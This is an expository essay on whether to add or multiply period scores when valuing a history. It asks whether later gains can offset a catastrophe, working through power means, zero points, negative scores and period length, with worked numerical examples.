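# Multiplying scores across time periods, and whether later gains can offset a catastrophe

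## Adding and multiplying scores over time

Philosophers, economists and planners sometimes need to judge how good a whole history is, such as a single life, a century of public policy or the entire future of humanity. A common method is to divide the history into periods, score how well things go in each, and combine the scores into one. Most people who use this method add the scores, which implies that enough good periods make up for a terrible one. Those who find this unacceptable can simply multiply the scores instead.

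The philosopher Toby Ord develops a version of the additive method in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment and takes the area under the curve as the value of the future. This area equals the average height times the duration, so a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good, other things being equal. The method assumes little more than that value is at least roughly quantitative and that each contribution to it has a date, so that a total over time makes sense. The height can represent happiness minus suffering, but it can also reflect art, knowledge, or inequality between people alive at the same time.

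### The two rules

A *period score* is the number given to one stretch of time. A history with T periods has the scores s₁, s₂, …, s_T. All scores here are zero or higher.

Sum rule: value = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

Product rule: value = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

Two histories of ten periods show how far the rules can disagree.

| History | Period scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | ten periods at 1 | 10 | 1 |
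| Disaster, then prosperity | one period at 0, then nine at 2 | 18 | 0 |

The steady history is the *baseline*, the scores each period would have had without the disaster or the gains. Later gains *offset* a loss when the history with both ranks at least as high as the baseline. Under the sum rule, the nine gains more than offset the loss, since scores of about 1.11 in those nine periods would be enough to bring the total back to 10. Under the product rule, the gains don't offset the loss, and wouldn't even if each of the nine periods scored a million.

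When scores are added, raising one period's score from 1 to 2 adds one point to the total, whatever the other periods' scores are. When scores are multiplied, the same improvement doubles the total, so the number of points it adds depends on the scores of all the other periods. If any of those scores is zero, the total stays at zero despite the improvement.

### The argument for multiplying

Under the sum rule, large enough later gains can offset any loss, and in a long future the gain needed in each century is very small. Ord remarks that most species in humanity's position could look forward to about 10,000 more centuries. If each of those centuries scores 1, a century that scores zero lowers the total by one ten-thousandth, and an improvement of about 0.01 percent in each of the remaining centuries makes up for it. If ruining one century were the means to a large enough improvement, a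 planner following the sum rule would ruin it deliberately, even though the people who live through it are not the people who benefit later.

When scores are multiplied across periods, later gains cannot offset a score of zero, because the product stays at zero however high the later scores are and however many periods follow. Perhaps the argument's most practical attraction is that the planner does not need to know how good the later periods would be, so an adviser's inflated forecasts of the world after the disaster cannot change the decision. The argument applies only to a score of exactly zero, so small nonzero scores need separate treatment.

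Discounting, which economists use to give later periods less weight, is a poor substitute for multiplying scores. In the table, the later gains still offset the loss in the first period unless each period counts for about half as much as the one before it, or less. Discounting that steep would protect the present from sacrifice only by giving the future almost no weight, so a disaster in a distant period would barely lower the total.

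The intuition behind the argument is widespread. According to the essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war in the coming decades because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. The essay attributes this reaction to uncertainty, since nobody can know what such distant effects will be. That explanation doesn't support multiplying scores over adding them, because a planner who adds can also give doubtful gains a low probability. The argument for multiplying makes the stronger claim that the gains would not justify the war even if they were certain.

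A defender of addition can also reply that a way of valuing histories is only one part of morality. Ord says that his framework does not cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules, and a planner who adds scores could accept a rule against deliberately ruining a generation. This reply is fair, but the history with the ruined century still ranks higher, even though the rule forbids the planner to choose it.

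The importance of adding is clearest in population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) observe that additive separability, the property of a total built from independent contributions, seems crucial to whether the survival of civilisation matters more than the welfare of people now alive. They also show that a wide range of non-additive views agree with additive ones once the population that nobody's choices affect is large enough. Their result concerns people rather than periods, so it does not transfer directly, but it suggests that giving up addition may change fewer verdicts than one expects.

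Heitzig and Potham (2025) make a closely related argument about time periods in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They design an objective for AI systems meant to preserve human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. They measure power in bits, so a person who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. They want to discourage the system from trading present human power against later power, and illustrate this with two people and two periods. In one history, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2 in the first period, and they swap in the second. In the other history, both have 1 bit at first and 2 later. Heitzig and Potham want the first history to rank higher because its periods are more alike.

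They get this result without multiplying the periods. Each period receives a negative score, which grows in size as people lose power, and they apply an exponent slightly above 1 to that size before adding the scores over time. With an exponent of 1 and no discounting, the two example histories tie at −1.5. With an exponent of 1.1, the value in their simulation, the even history scores about −1.457 and the other about −1.467. The method therefore mildly favors evenness but is far from ruling out sacrificing one period for gains in another.

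A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), starts from axioms for combining periods. The axioms allow three possibilities: a plain discounted sum, a formula that favours unequal periods and a formula that penalises them. Heitzig and Potham choose the third because they want the system to reduce inequality over time, so the axioms do not themselves require the aversion to sacrifice. In this formula, each period contributes a penalty of 2^(−ηP), where P is the power of the whole group in that period and η sets the strength of the aversion. The penalty shrinks towards zero as power grows, but it never becomes a credit.

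Suppose eight people have 4 bits each, the paper's two inequality parameters are set to 1, and there is no discount. The group's power is then P = 1 and each period carries a penalty of 0.5, which makes 5 over ten periods. If all eight fall to 0 bits for one period, P drops to −3 and that period alone carries a penalty of 8. Even perfect conditions in every later period cannot bring the total back down to 5, so no later gain offsets the loss. Over twenty periods, however, the baseline penalty is 10, and sufficiently large later gains do offset it. A bounded sum can therefore block some sacrifices that a plain sum would allow, without multiplying over periods, but its protection weakens as the future gets longer, unlike the protection from a zero under the product rule.

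### Temporary and permanent catastrophe

The rules treat two kinds of catastrophe very differently. A *temporary catastrophe* is a period that scores at or near zero but can be followed by good periods. A *permanent catastrophe*, such as extinction, is a loss after which every period is bad or empty. Ord's existential catastrophes are permanent because they irrevocably destroy humanity's long-term potential. He contrasts his curves with earlier diagrams by other writers that include collapses from which recovery is possible.

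When disaster strikes the same steady history in the fourth period, the scores sum to 9 if the world then returns to its baseline and to 3 if nothing follows. Addition therefore penalizes permanent catastrophe heavily, because all the later scores are missing, and the penalty grows with the length of the lost future. This is why Ord can say that a small change in extinction risk has an expected value proportional to humanity's entire potential. Taking extinction seriously doesn't require multiplying scores, and under either rule later gains can't offset a permanent catastrophe because no gains follow it.

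The dispute is therefore about temporary catastrophes. Awkwardly, the product rule gives 0 both to the history that recovers and to the one that ends. Only the sum reflects the view that recovery after a terrible century is far better than extinction.

Multiplying may appeal partly because a zero really is permanent in some processes. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30 percent in a year of good weather and shrinks by 25 percent in a bad one. Its size is multiplied by 1.3 in each good year and by 0.75 in each bad one, because each change is proportional to the current population. If any factor is zero, the plants are gone, whatever the weather does next. But a period score measures how good a period is, whereas a growth factor measures how much a year changes the population that later years start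 from. If a history has a score of 0 followed by nine 2s, the recovery has by assumption taken place, so giving the whole history a value of zero has to be justified by an ethical judgement about that history.

### Expected utility and the zero of a scale

Planners rarely know whether a catastrophe would be temporary. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*. To calculate it, multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by its probability, then add up the results. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 1* gives the example of choosing between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand. The second option has an expected value of ten lives, so a planner using this method would choose it, even though it will probably save nobody.

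The method already leads to some caution when it is applied to the table with the sum of period scores as the utility. Suppose that the disaster either leads to the nine good periods or turns out to be permanent, in which case every score is zero. The gamble's expected total is 18 times the probability of recovery, while the steady history gives a certain 10. A planner who adds scores will therefore refuse the gamble if the probability of recovery is below five in nine and accept it if the probability is higher. The argument for multiplying is about the case where recovery is certain.

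These calculations also depend on the kind of scale the scores have. Mass has a *ratio scale*. Its unit is arbitrary, but zero means no mass, so "twice as heavy" is true in both kilograms and pounds. On the Celsius scale, both the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Converting to Fahrenheit changes both, and it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10. Utilities in the economist's usual sense also have an arbitrary zero and unit, because analysts infer them from choices between gambles, which determine only how the differences between outcomes compare.

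Ord points out that his notion of value differs from ordinary utility in assuming a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero. He needs the zero because extinction shortens a history, and how bad that is depends on whether the missing periods would have scored above zero. If they would have scored below zero, the sum rule counts their absence as a gain. The product rule needs a meaningful zero even to compare histories of equal length. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks what real-world operation the plus sign could stand for when we add well-being. For mass, the operation is putting two objects together on a balance. Nebel considers several counterparts for well-being, including joining segments of a life end to end, and concludes that each commits us to highly controversial claims about the good.

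### Where the two rules come from

Both rules are old and come mostly from outside the debate about catastrophe. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that a doubling is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, ranking positive scores by their product is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. *The Geometric Expectation*, an essay by Garrabrant, discusses this link in betting and bargaining. John Nash argued in 1950 that two rational bargainers will settle on the agreement with the largest product of their gains. For combining scores over time, economists settled on addition. Tjalling Koopmans gave the discounted sum its classic axioms in 1960. Piacquadio's *The ethics of intergenerational risk* (2017) calls its extension to uncertain outcomes the most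 prominent welfare criterion for risks that span generations, but objects that it discriminates against later generations. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that experimental and observational data contradict the discounted sum as a description of how people choose in many settings. Decision analysts looked for alternatives. *A Utility Function for Time Streams Having Inter-Period Dependencies* dealt with people whose attitude to risk in one period depends on what happens in the periods next to it. Ralph Keeney had already set out, in 1974, conditions under which a utility function over several attributes must be either additive or multiplicative. His multiplicative form differs from the product rule because each of its factors is 1 plus a weighted score, so a score of zero contributes a factor of 1 and does not make the whole product zero.

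## When the arithmetic lets later gains offset a loss

Under the product rule, later gains can offset any positive score, however small, if those gains are large enough. A score of zero cannot be offset, because the product stays at zero whatever follows. Both results assume that the planner knows every score in advance.

The result that later gains cannot offset a zero also requires every baseline score to be positive. If some other period scores zero in both histories, perhaps because of a disaster long ago, both products are zero and the histories tie. Any loss then counts as offset under the definition, even without later gains.

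When all scores are positive, the two histories can be compared by dividing the product for the history with the disaster by the product for the baseline history. Periods that score the same in both cancel out, leaving a ratio below 1 for the disaster period and a ratio above 1 for each improved period. The gains offset the loss exactly when these ratios multiply to at least 1. If a disaster cuts one period to a hundredth of its baseline score, the ratios for the improved periods must therefore multiply to at least 100. One later period at a hundred times its baseline would be enough, as would two periods at ten times theirs.

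### Counting the good periods

Suppose that every period has the same baseline score b. A disaster lowers one period to c, and k later periods rise to g. The gains offset the loss under these conditions:

Product rule: c × gᵏ ≥ bᵏ⁺¹

Sum rule: c + k × g ≥ (k + 1) × b

Solving each line for k gives the number of good periods it takes.

Product rule: k ≥ log(b/c) ÷ log(g/b)

Sum rule: k ≥ (b − c) ÷ (g − b)

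Suppose the baseline score is 1 per period, a disaster period scores 0.01, and each later period scores 2. Offsetting the disaster takes seven later periods if the scores are multiplied (6.64, rounded up) and one if they are added (0.99, rounded up). Multiplying makes the loss harder to offset, but seven periods is a modest number.

The number of good periods needed to offset a disaster grows slowly as the disaster gets worse. Ten periods at 2 offset a score of 0.001, twenty offset one millionth, and thirty offset one billionth, so each thousandfold drop in the score requires only about ten more good periods. But if the disaster scores zero, no number of good periods can offset it. A planner who multiplies scores therefore has to care a great deal about whether a terrible century scores zero or one billionth, although it is hard to imagine an observer who could tell these apart.

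The gains needed to offset a ruined century can be tiny under either rule if the future is very long. In the earlier example of 10,000 centuries with a baseline of 1, the sum rule requires an improvement of about 0.01 percent in each remaining century. The product rule requires about 0.046 percent if the ruined century scores 0.01, and about 0.14 percent if it scores one millionth. Anyone who objects to the sum rule because it lets imperceptible improvements offset a ruined century has nearly the same reason to object to the product rule, unless the ruined century scores exactly zero.

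Having many later periods is not enough to offset a loss, because the gains might fade. Suppose the periods after the disaster score 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with the gain over the baseline halving each time. Under the sum rule, the first seven of these periods offset a fall to 0.01. Under the product rule, no number of them does, because their scores multiply to less than 2.4.

People who build country rankings face the same issue when they combine separate statistics, such as income and school enrolment, into one index. They must decide whether a high value on one statistic can make up for a low value on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends geometric aggregation, which multiplies the values, to modellers who want "some degree" of protection against such offsetting. A surplus in one statistic can still offset a deficit in another, but a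 country with a low value needs much higher values elsewhere than it would if the values were added. The handbook considers both adding and multiplying unsuitable for an analyst who believes that economic performance cannot compensate at all for environmental damage.

### A cap on the score

So far, the scores of later periods have had no upper limit, but many scales have a highest score, or *cap*. For example, one common method in the OECD handbook rescales each statistic to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Period scores would also have a cap if they measured each period as a fraction of the best possible period.

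With a cap of 1, a later period can gain at most the difference between its baseline and 1. The table shows how many later periods must rise to the cap to offset one period at 0.01, calculated from the two formulas.

| Baseline score | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 989 | 4,602 |
| 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

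A cap on scores can make a loss very hard to offset under either the sum rule or the product rule. With a baseline of 0.9, offsetting the loss takes 9 later periods under the sum rule and 43 under the product rule. With a baseline of 0.99, it takes 98 under the sum rule. The room left for improvement can therefore matter more than whether scores are added or multiplied.

If only a few periods remain, later gains can't offset some losses even when the baseline is below the cap. With a baseline of b, a cap of M and n later periods, the lowest disaster score that later gains can offset under the product rule is b × (b/M)ⁿ. For a baseline of 0.9, a cap of 1 and nine later periods, this is about 0.35, so no later gains can make up for a lower score in the ranking. Under the sum rule, nine periods at the cap are just enough to offset a score of zero.

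Every loss, however small, is beyond repair only if the later periods are already at the cap in the baseline. No later gains are then possible, so the sum rule gives the same result as the product rule. This case does little to support the argument for multiplying. That argument is aimed at people who are tempted to sacrifice a century because they expect the future to become far better than it would otherwise have been, which is impossible when the baseline is at the cap.

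### Products as sums of logarithms

The formula for the product rule is the same as the one for the sum rule, with logarithms in place of the scores, since log(b/c) = log b − log c and log(g/b) = log g − log b. As with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, ranking positive scores by their product is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. If the logarithm of zero is treated as minus infinity, both rankings also put any history containing a zero below every history without one.

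In the example with a cap, the disaster lowers one period's score from 0.9 to 0.01, which lowers the score's natural logarithm from about −0.105 to about −4.605, a loss of 4.5. Each later period that rises from 0.9 to 1 raises the logarithm from about −0.105 to 0, a gain of 0.105. The loss is about 42.7 times that gain, so it takes 43 such periods to offset the disaster, as the table shows. Adding the logarithms gives the same result as multiplying the scores.

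Computer scientists use this equivalence. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, give exact algorithms for dividing indivisible goods among people so that the product of their utilities is as large as possible. The algorithms also work for other objectives that add up a separate term for each person, provided that extra utility counts for less the more a person already has. The product qualifies because its logarithm is such a sum. The equivalence holds for histories whose scores are known. Yao and Sun (2020), in *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards*, point out that it fails under uncertainty, because the average of the logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average.

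A theorem by János Aczél generalises the point to any rule that combines scores two at a time, provided that the grouping makes no difference, the result changes smoothly, and raising either score always raises the result. As Marichal (2009) explains in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, every such rule is equivalent to rescaling the scores, adding them and undoing the rescaling. The sum rule needs no rescaling, while the product rule uses the logarithm. The theorem covers the product rule only for positive scores, because if one score is zero, raising the other doesn't raise the result.

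Whether later gains can offset a zero therefore depends on the rescaling. Suppose a planner rescales each period's score s to v(s), where v rises with s, and adds up the results. If v(0) is finite, a zero in place of the baseline score b lowers the total by the finite amount v(b) − v(0). Each later period at a fixed score g above b raises the total by v(g) − v(b), so enough such periods make up for the zero. If v(s) instead falls without limit as s approaches zero, a zero lowers the total by an infinite amount, and no finite number of later gains can make up for it.

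Giving extra weight to low scores does not by itself prevent later gains from offsetting a loss. The square root gives low scores extra weight, as the logarithm does, but its lowest value is zero. With a baseline of 1, if a planner adds square roots, three later periods at 2 offset a period at zero.

Another rescaling, −1/s, has no floor and is stricter than the logarithm, so adding scores rescaled this way protects a disaster period better than multiplying the original scores. A fall from 1 to 0.01 lowers the total by 99 points, because the rescaled score drops from −1 to −100. Raising a later period from 1 to 2 adds back half a point, so it takes 198 such periods to offset the fall. Even an astronomically high score in a later period adds back less than one point, so at least 100 later periods must improve. Under the product rule, raising a single later period from 1 to 100 is enough.

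Later gains can also offset a zero when scores are multiplied. Suppose the planner adds 1 to each score before multiplying, a simple case of the form that Keeney studied. The steady history of ten periods at 1 then has a value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The history with one zero followed by nine periods at 2 ranks higher, with a value of 1 × 3⁹, or 19,683. The sum rule also has a multiplicative version. If the planner replaces each score s with eˢ and multiplies the results, the ranking is the same as under the sum rule, and a zero becomes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

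"Multiply, do not add" is therefore a poor summary of the product rule, since a planner can follow the slogan without protecting anything, or ignore it and still get the full protection. The rule's ethical claim is that equal proportional changes matter equally at every level. On this view, a fall from 1 to 0.1 is as bad as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and so on without end. Someone who wants zeros to be beyond repair may find that attractive. But the same claim implies that doubling a very good century's score from 100 to 200 fully compensates for halving a very bad one's from 0.02 to 0.01. People who turn to multiplication to protect the worst periods may not welcome that result.

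### What economists already add

Economists have long added scores that have no lower bound. A standard formula gives the utility of consumption c as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. *Optimal Random Taxation* (2026) uses this property in a proof about taxes set by lottery. The best policy must do at least as well as some ordinary feasible policy, which it could not do if it let consumption get arbitrarily close to zero.

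*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under the risk of human extinction, uses a version of the same formula with θ in place of γ. At θ = 1 it becomes the logarithm. When θ is above 1, the study's preferred case, utility cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1) however rich humanity becomes. With θ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/c, which ranks histories of equal length the same way as adding −1/s. So a widely used form of addition penalizes extreme poverty more than the product rule does, and also limits how much later riches can contribute.

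But these formulas apply to consumption, while a period score is supposed to measure how good the period is. If the scores are consumption levels, multiplying them is equivalent to adding logarithmic utilities, which few economists would find surprising. If the scores already reflect how little a rich society gains from more wealth, multiplying them discounts gains at high scores a second time. A defender of the product rule then needs a further reason why the same improvement in human welfare should count for less in a period that is going well.

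### The family of power means

The sum and product rules correspond to two members of a family called *power means*, which runs from ordinary averaging to considering only the worst period. A history's power mean with exponent p is the average of its scores' p-th powers, raised to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the number of periods divided by the sum of 1/s. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product of T scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For histories of equal length, the arithmetic mean gives the same ranking as the sum rule, and the geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product rule.

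The table applies four means from the family to the history with one terrible period and nine at 2, with the terrible period scored 0.01 instead of 0. The steady baseline of ten periods at 1 has a value of 1 under every mean, so the gains offset the loss if the value is at least 1. The last two columns show how many later periods at 2 are needed to offset a score of 0.01 and a score of 0.

| Mean | Exponent | Value of the history | Periods to offset 0.01 | Periods to offset 0 |
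|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1.18 | 7 | never |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.096 | 198 | never |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.01 | never | never |

The values fall from top to bottom because, as Marichal shows, a lower exponent always gives a lower mean for the same scores, unless all the scores are equal. A baseline with equal scores in every period has the same mean under every exponent, so lowering the exponent can move a history with a disaster from above the baseline to below it, but never the reverse.

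Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use the family to judge candidates by the utilities of the voters, and their method carries over if periods take the place of voters. They rescale each score to (sᵖ − 1)/p, or to log s when p = 0. The average of the rescaled scores is then the rescaled power mean, so every member with a finite exponent is another case of adding. This also gives an offset formula for the whole family. When p is not zero, the number of good periods it takes is

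k ≥ (bᵖ − cᵖ) ÷ (gᵖ − bᵖ),

and at p = 0 the formula with logarithms takes its place. For p = 1 it reduces to the formula for the sum rule.

With any positive exponent, the rescaled scores have a floor, reached at a score of zero, so later gains can offset a zero. With any negative exponent, they have a ceiling but no floor, so even a perfect later period restores only a limited amount. The product rule, or geometric mean, has neither a floor nor a ceiling. It is the most lenient member of the family under which nothing can offset a zero, and a single period with a high enough score can still offset any smaller loss.

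Heitzig and Potham's second formula, with its penalty of 2^(−ηP) for each period, also belongs to this family. With 2^P as the period score, the exponent is −η, and when η = 1 the formula ranks histories by their harmonic mean. This explains why later gains in the earlier example failed to offset the disaster over ten periods but succeeded over twenty. The disaster added 7.5 to the total penalty, and each later period could remove up to, but not including, 0.5, so offsetting the disaster took at least 16 later periods.

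Economists use the family to combine the welfare of different people. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) credits it to Anthony Atkinson and describes axioms that single out the members with exponents of 1 or below. One of these axioms is the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours a more equal distribution, other things being equal. Applied to periods, it would favour histories with more equal scores across time. A planner might accept the principle for people but doubt that it should apply to centuries. Even a planner who accepts all the axioms still has to choose the exponent, which determines whether later gains can offset a period that scores zero.

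Someone who wants later gains never to offset a loss, even one that stops well short of zero, has to use the minimum, which is at the end of the family. As Armstrong and Mattei note, a single score determines the minimum, so no rescaling turns it into a sum. It is the only member in the table with this property, and the only one that "do not add" describes accurately. If the baseline is the same in every period, any period that falls below it lowers the minimum, and no later gain can raise the minimum again.

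Judging a history only by its lowest-scoring period has the drawback of ignoring all the others. A history with one period at 0.01 and nine at 2 ties with a history that has nine periods at 0.01 and one at 2. After one terrible period, a planner who uses this rule has no reason to prevent another that is equally bad.

The OECD handbook suggests a different approach for analysts who reject compensation between statistics, which is to use only the order of the values and ignore the size of the differences. This works less well for periods of history, because a planner who counted the periods in which each history does better would choose the disaster followed by prosperity over the steady history. The history with the disaster is worse in one period and better in nine.

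## What multiplication demands of the scores and the periods

A planner who multiplies scores has to decide what a score of zero stands for, whether scores can be negative, how long a period lasts and how many periods a history has. These choices can reverse the ranking of two histories, and they matter much less to a planner who adds scores.

### The zero point

Suppose one history has scores of 1 and 4 and another has scores of 2 and 2.5. Their products are 4 and 5, so the second history ranks higher. Adding 10 to every score changes the products to 154 and 150, so the first history then ranks higher. Under the sum rule, the first history ranks higher before and after the change, because the change raises both sums by 20.

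Adding a constant k to every score makes the products (k + 1)(k + 4) = k² + 5k + 4 and (k + 2)(k + 2.5) = k² + 4.5k + 5, so their order switches once k exceeds 2. As k grows, the difference between the products depends mostly on the middle terms, whose coefficients, 5 and 4.5, are the sums of the original scores. A planner who places the zero far below all the actual scores therefore gets nearly the same ranking as under the sum rule. Ordinary utilities are unsuitable for multiplying because their zero is arbitrary.

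Changing the unit doesn't affect which history has the larger product, as long as both histories have the same number of periods. Doubling every score in the example multiplies both products by four. Each period can even have its own unit, just as each person can in Skyrms and Narens (2019), *Measuring the hedonimeter*. Suppose Peter's utility is 5 under option A and 4 under option B, while Paul's is 2 under A and 3 under B. The products are 10 for A and 12 for B, which favours B. If Peter's unit shrinks so that his numbers become 100 times as large, the products are 1,000 and 1,200, which still favours B. The sums, however, change from 7 for both options to 502 for A and 403 for B, which favours A.

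*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes a trade-off between adding people's scores and multiplying them. Among rules that meet a few standard conditions, such as treating everyone alike, essentially only the sum allows an arbitrary zero for each person's scores, and only the product allows an arbitrary unit. If we apply this to periods instead of people, multiplying lets a planner score each century by a different method without knowing how the units compare. This is useful because a common unit for distant centuries is hard to find.

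Skyrms and Narens use time to find a non-arbitrary zero for pleasure and pain. An experience that lasts no time has no value, so the zero is the intensity at which prolonging an experience doesn't change its value. They build on *Back to Bentham?* (1997), by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, whose first axiom is that adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged.

This zero is in the wrong place for the argument about catastrophe. If humanity safely hibernated for a century, that century would be neutral, and the product rule would absurdly give the whole history a value of zero, even though nothing bad had happened to anyone. The construction also relies on addition. As Nebel explains in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, the standard way to build a ratio scale is to compare objects that combine additively. Skyrms and Narens accordingly add each person's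 pleasure over time and multiply only across people.

The best repair is to measure every score from a reference point that suits the purpose. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), a paper on how much welfare is lost when players each pursue their own interests, multiplies together the players' surpluses over a reference outcome. Adding 10 to all of a player's utilities also raises the reference outcome by 10, so the surplus stays the same. In bargaining, the obvious reference outcome is what happens if the talks fail, but a century has no equivalent, so the planner has to set the zero by convention, as the designers of the Human Development Index do for its components. Zero is the only score that later gains can never offset, so the planner who sets it is deciding in advance which conditions nothing can make up for, and multiplying the scores applies that decision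 without justifying it.

### Negative scores

If zero is set above the worst possible conditions, some periods can have negative scores. Two disastrous periods scoring −3 and −2 have a product of 6, which is higher than the product of 4 from two periods that each score 2. A third disaster makes the product negative, and a fourth makes it positive again.

Skyrms and Narens suggest a repair for cases in which every score is negative, by multiplying the sizes of the scores and putting a minus sign in front. They compare giving one person −1 and another −20 with giving both −5. The results are −20 and −25, so the first option ranks higher, even though it leaves one person far worse off than anyone in the second. Applied to periods, the repair favours one atrocious period and one mildly bad period over two moderately bad ones, which is the opposite of what someone who chose multiplication to protect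 the worst period would want.

Histories that mix good and bad periods are harder still. Skyrms and Narens consider dividing the product of the good scores by 1 plus the product of the bad ones, ignoring minus signs. A history with scores of 2 and −1 then has a value of 1, as does a history with scores of 1 and 0. But measuring bad scores in a smaller unit, so that −1 becomes −10, lowers the first history's value to about 0.18, while a larger unit that turns −1 into −0.1 raises it to about 1.82. The second history's value stays at 1, so the arbitrary choice of unit determines which history ranks higher. Skyrms and Narens see no sensible way to combine the two kinds of score.

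Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that the difficulty is general. They require a ranking to be continuous, so that tiny changes in utilities don't abruptly reverse it, and to stay the same whatever unit is used for each person's utility. It must also place an outcome higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. When all utilities are positive, the only rankings that qualify are those that multiply utilities, possibly after raising each person's to a fixed power. Once utilities can be zero or negative, no ranking qualifies. If the last requirement covers only changes that benefit everyone, some rankings still qualify when utilities can be negative, but each of them lets one person's utility decide, which for histories would mean ranking them by the score of a single century.

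If a planner scores everything below the reference point as zero, a bad century and a far worse one get the same score. It is safer to set zero at the worst conditions a period could have, so that no score is negative. But almost every real catastrophe then gets a positive score, which large enough later gains can offset, and the absolute protection covers only a worst case that may never occur.

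### How long a period lasts

Suppose one day of a year scores 0 and the other 364 days score 1. If a planner treats the year as one period and averages the days, the year scores 0.997, but if the planner multiplies the daily scores, it scores 0.

Changing the length of the periods can reverse a ranking even when no score is zero. A year that scores 0.2 in one half and 1.8 in the other averages 1, so it beats a steady year at 0.9. If each half-year is a separate period, the products are 0.36 and 0.81, and the steady year wins. The ranking reverses because scores are averaged within periods but multiplied across them. When the score is constant within each period, dividing every period into ten equal parts raises each product to the tenth power and leaves the ranking unchanged.

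The choice of period therefore determines which sacrifices the product rule allows. If the periods are centuries, ninety good years can offset a ruined decade, because the planner averages the years within each century. If the periods are days, not even a thousand years of prosperity can offset one day at zero. Nothing in the argument for multiplying favours centuries over days, and an arbitrary choice of period is a poor basis for an absolute prohibition.

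A *product integral*, a continuous version of multiplication that Vito Volterra introduced in 1887, removes the dependence on period boundaries. The planner gives a score s(t) to every moment t and calculates the value of the history as

value = exp(∫ log s(t) dt).

This counts as multiplying because each short interval of the history contributes a factor, its score raised to the power of the interval's length, and the product of these factors approaches the formula as the intervals shrink. With time in years, a year at 2 contributes a factor of 2 and half a year at 2 contributes √2, so two halves multiply to the same factor as the whole year. The uneven year above gets 0.6 and the steady one 0.9, wherever the boundaries between periods fall.

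The repair makes the gap between zero and almost zero even stranger. One day at a billionth lowers the value of a year otherwise at 1 to about 0.945, a loss that a slightly better autumn could offset, while one second at exactly zero lowers it to 0. If the score touches zero only for an instant, the outcome depends on how it gets there. If it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a year and climbs back the same way, the value of the two years is e⁻², or about 0.135. If it falls as e^(−1/t), where t is the time left before the low point, the integral diverges and the value is 0. It is hard to think of a moral reason for treating the two declines so differently.

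The formula also requires a score for every moment, although some goods, such as a friendship or a finished piece of work, seem to belong to longer periods. The placement of zero matters more too, because if zero stands for a neutral state, as in Skyrms and Narens, one night of dreamless sleep gives a whole life a value of zero.

### How many periods there are

Adding a period scored at 0.9 to a history lowers its product by a tenth. Ten such periods have a product of about 0.35, and a hundred have a product of about 0.00003, so a history that ends after ten ranks above one that continues for a hundred. Any added period that scores below 1 makes a history worse. If scores run from 0 to 1, surviving for another period therefore lowers the product unless that period is perfect.

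Here the choice of unit can change the ranking. If the planner multiplies all scores by 10, the extra period scores 9 instead of 0.9, so adding it increases the product instead of reducing it. Comparing histories of different lengths therefore requires a fixed meaning for a score of 1 as well as a meaningful zero.

Population ethics faces the same constraint. Nebel (2023) argues in *Ethics without numbers* that if a ranking may depend only on the ratios between people's welfare levels, it cannot treat adding lives barely worth living as bad. Some economists get around this by imposing a norm, such as that zero must represent a neutral life. Nebel replies that it is unclear how this differs from assuming a more informative scale.

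A planner who accepts norms could give a score of 1 to any period that makes a history neither better nor worse. This works well as long as no period scores zero. *Back to Bentham?* proves that a ranking satisfies its axioms exactly when it adds up rescaled scores over time, with the neutral state rescaled to 0. The logarithm meets this condition if the neutral state scores 1, since log 1 = 0. The planner then follows the product rule, and good periods always raise the total. But the planner must identify two points on the scale, the neutral state and the conditions that nothing can offset.

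The planner must also decide how to score the periods after extinction. If they score zero, every history that ends in extinction has a product of zero, so postponing extinction by a million years has no value. If the planner leaves them out, the effect is the same as scoring them 1, so extinction ranks above survival whenever the scores in those periods would have multiplied to less than 1 had humanity survived.

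The geometric mean removes the special role of the number 1. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10, however long the history is. If every period so far has scored 0.9, adding another period with the same score leaves the mean unchanged.

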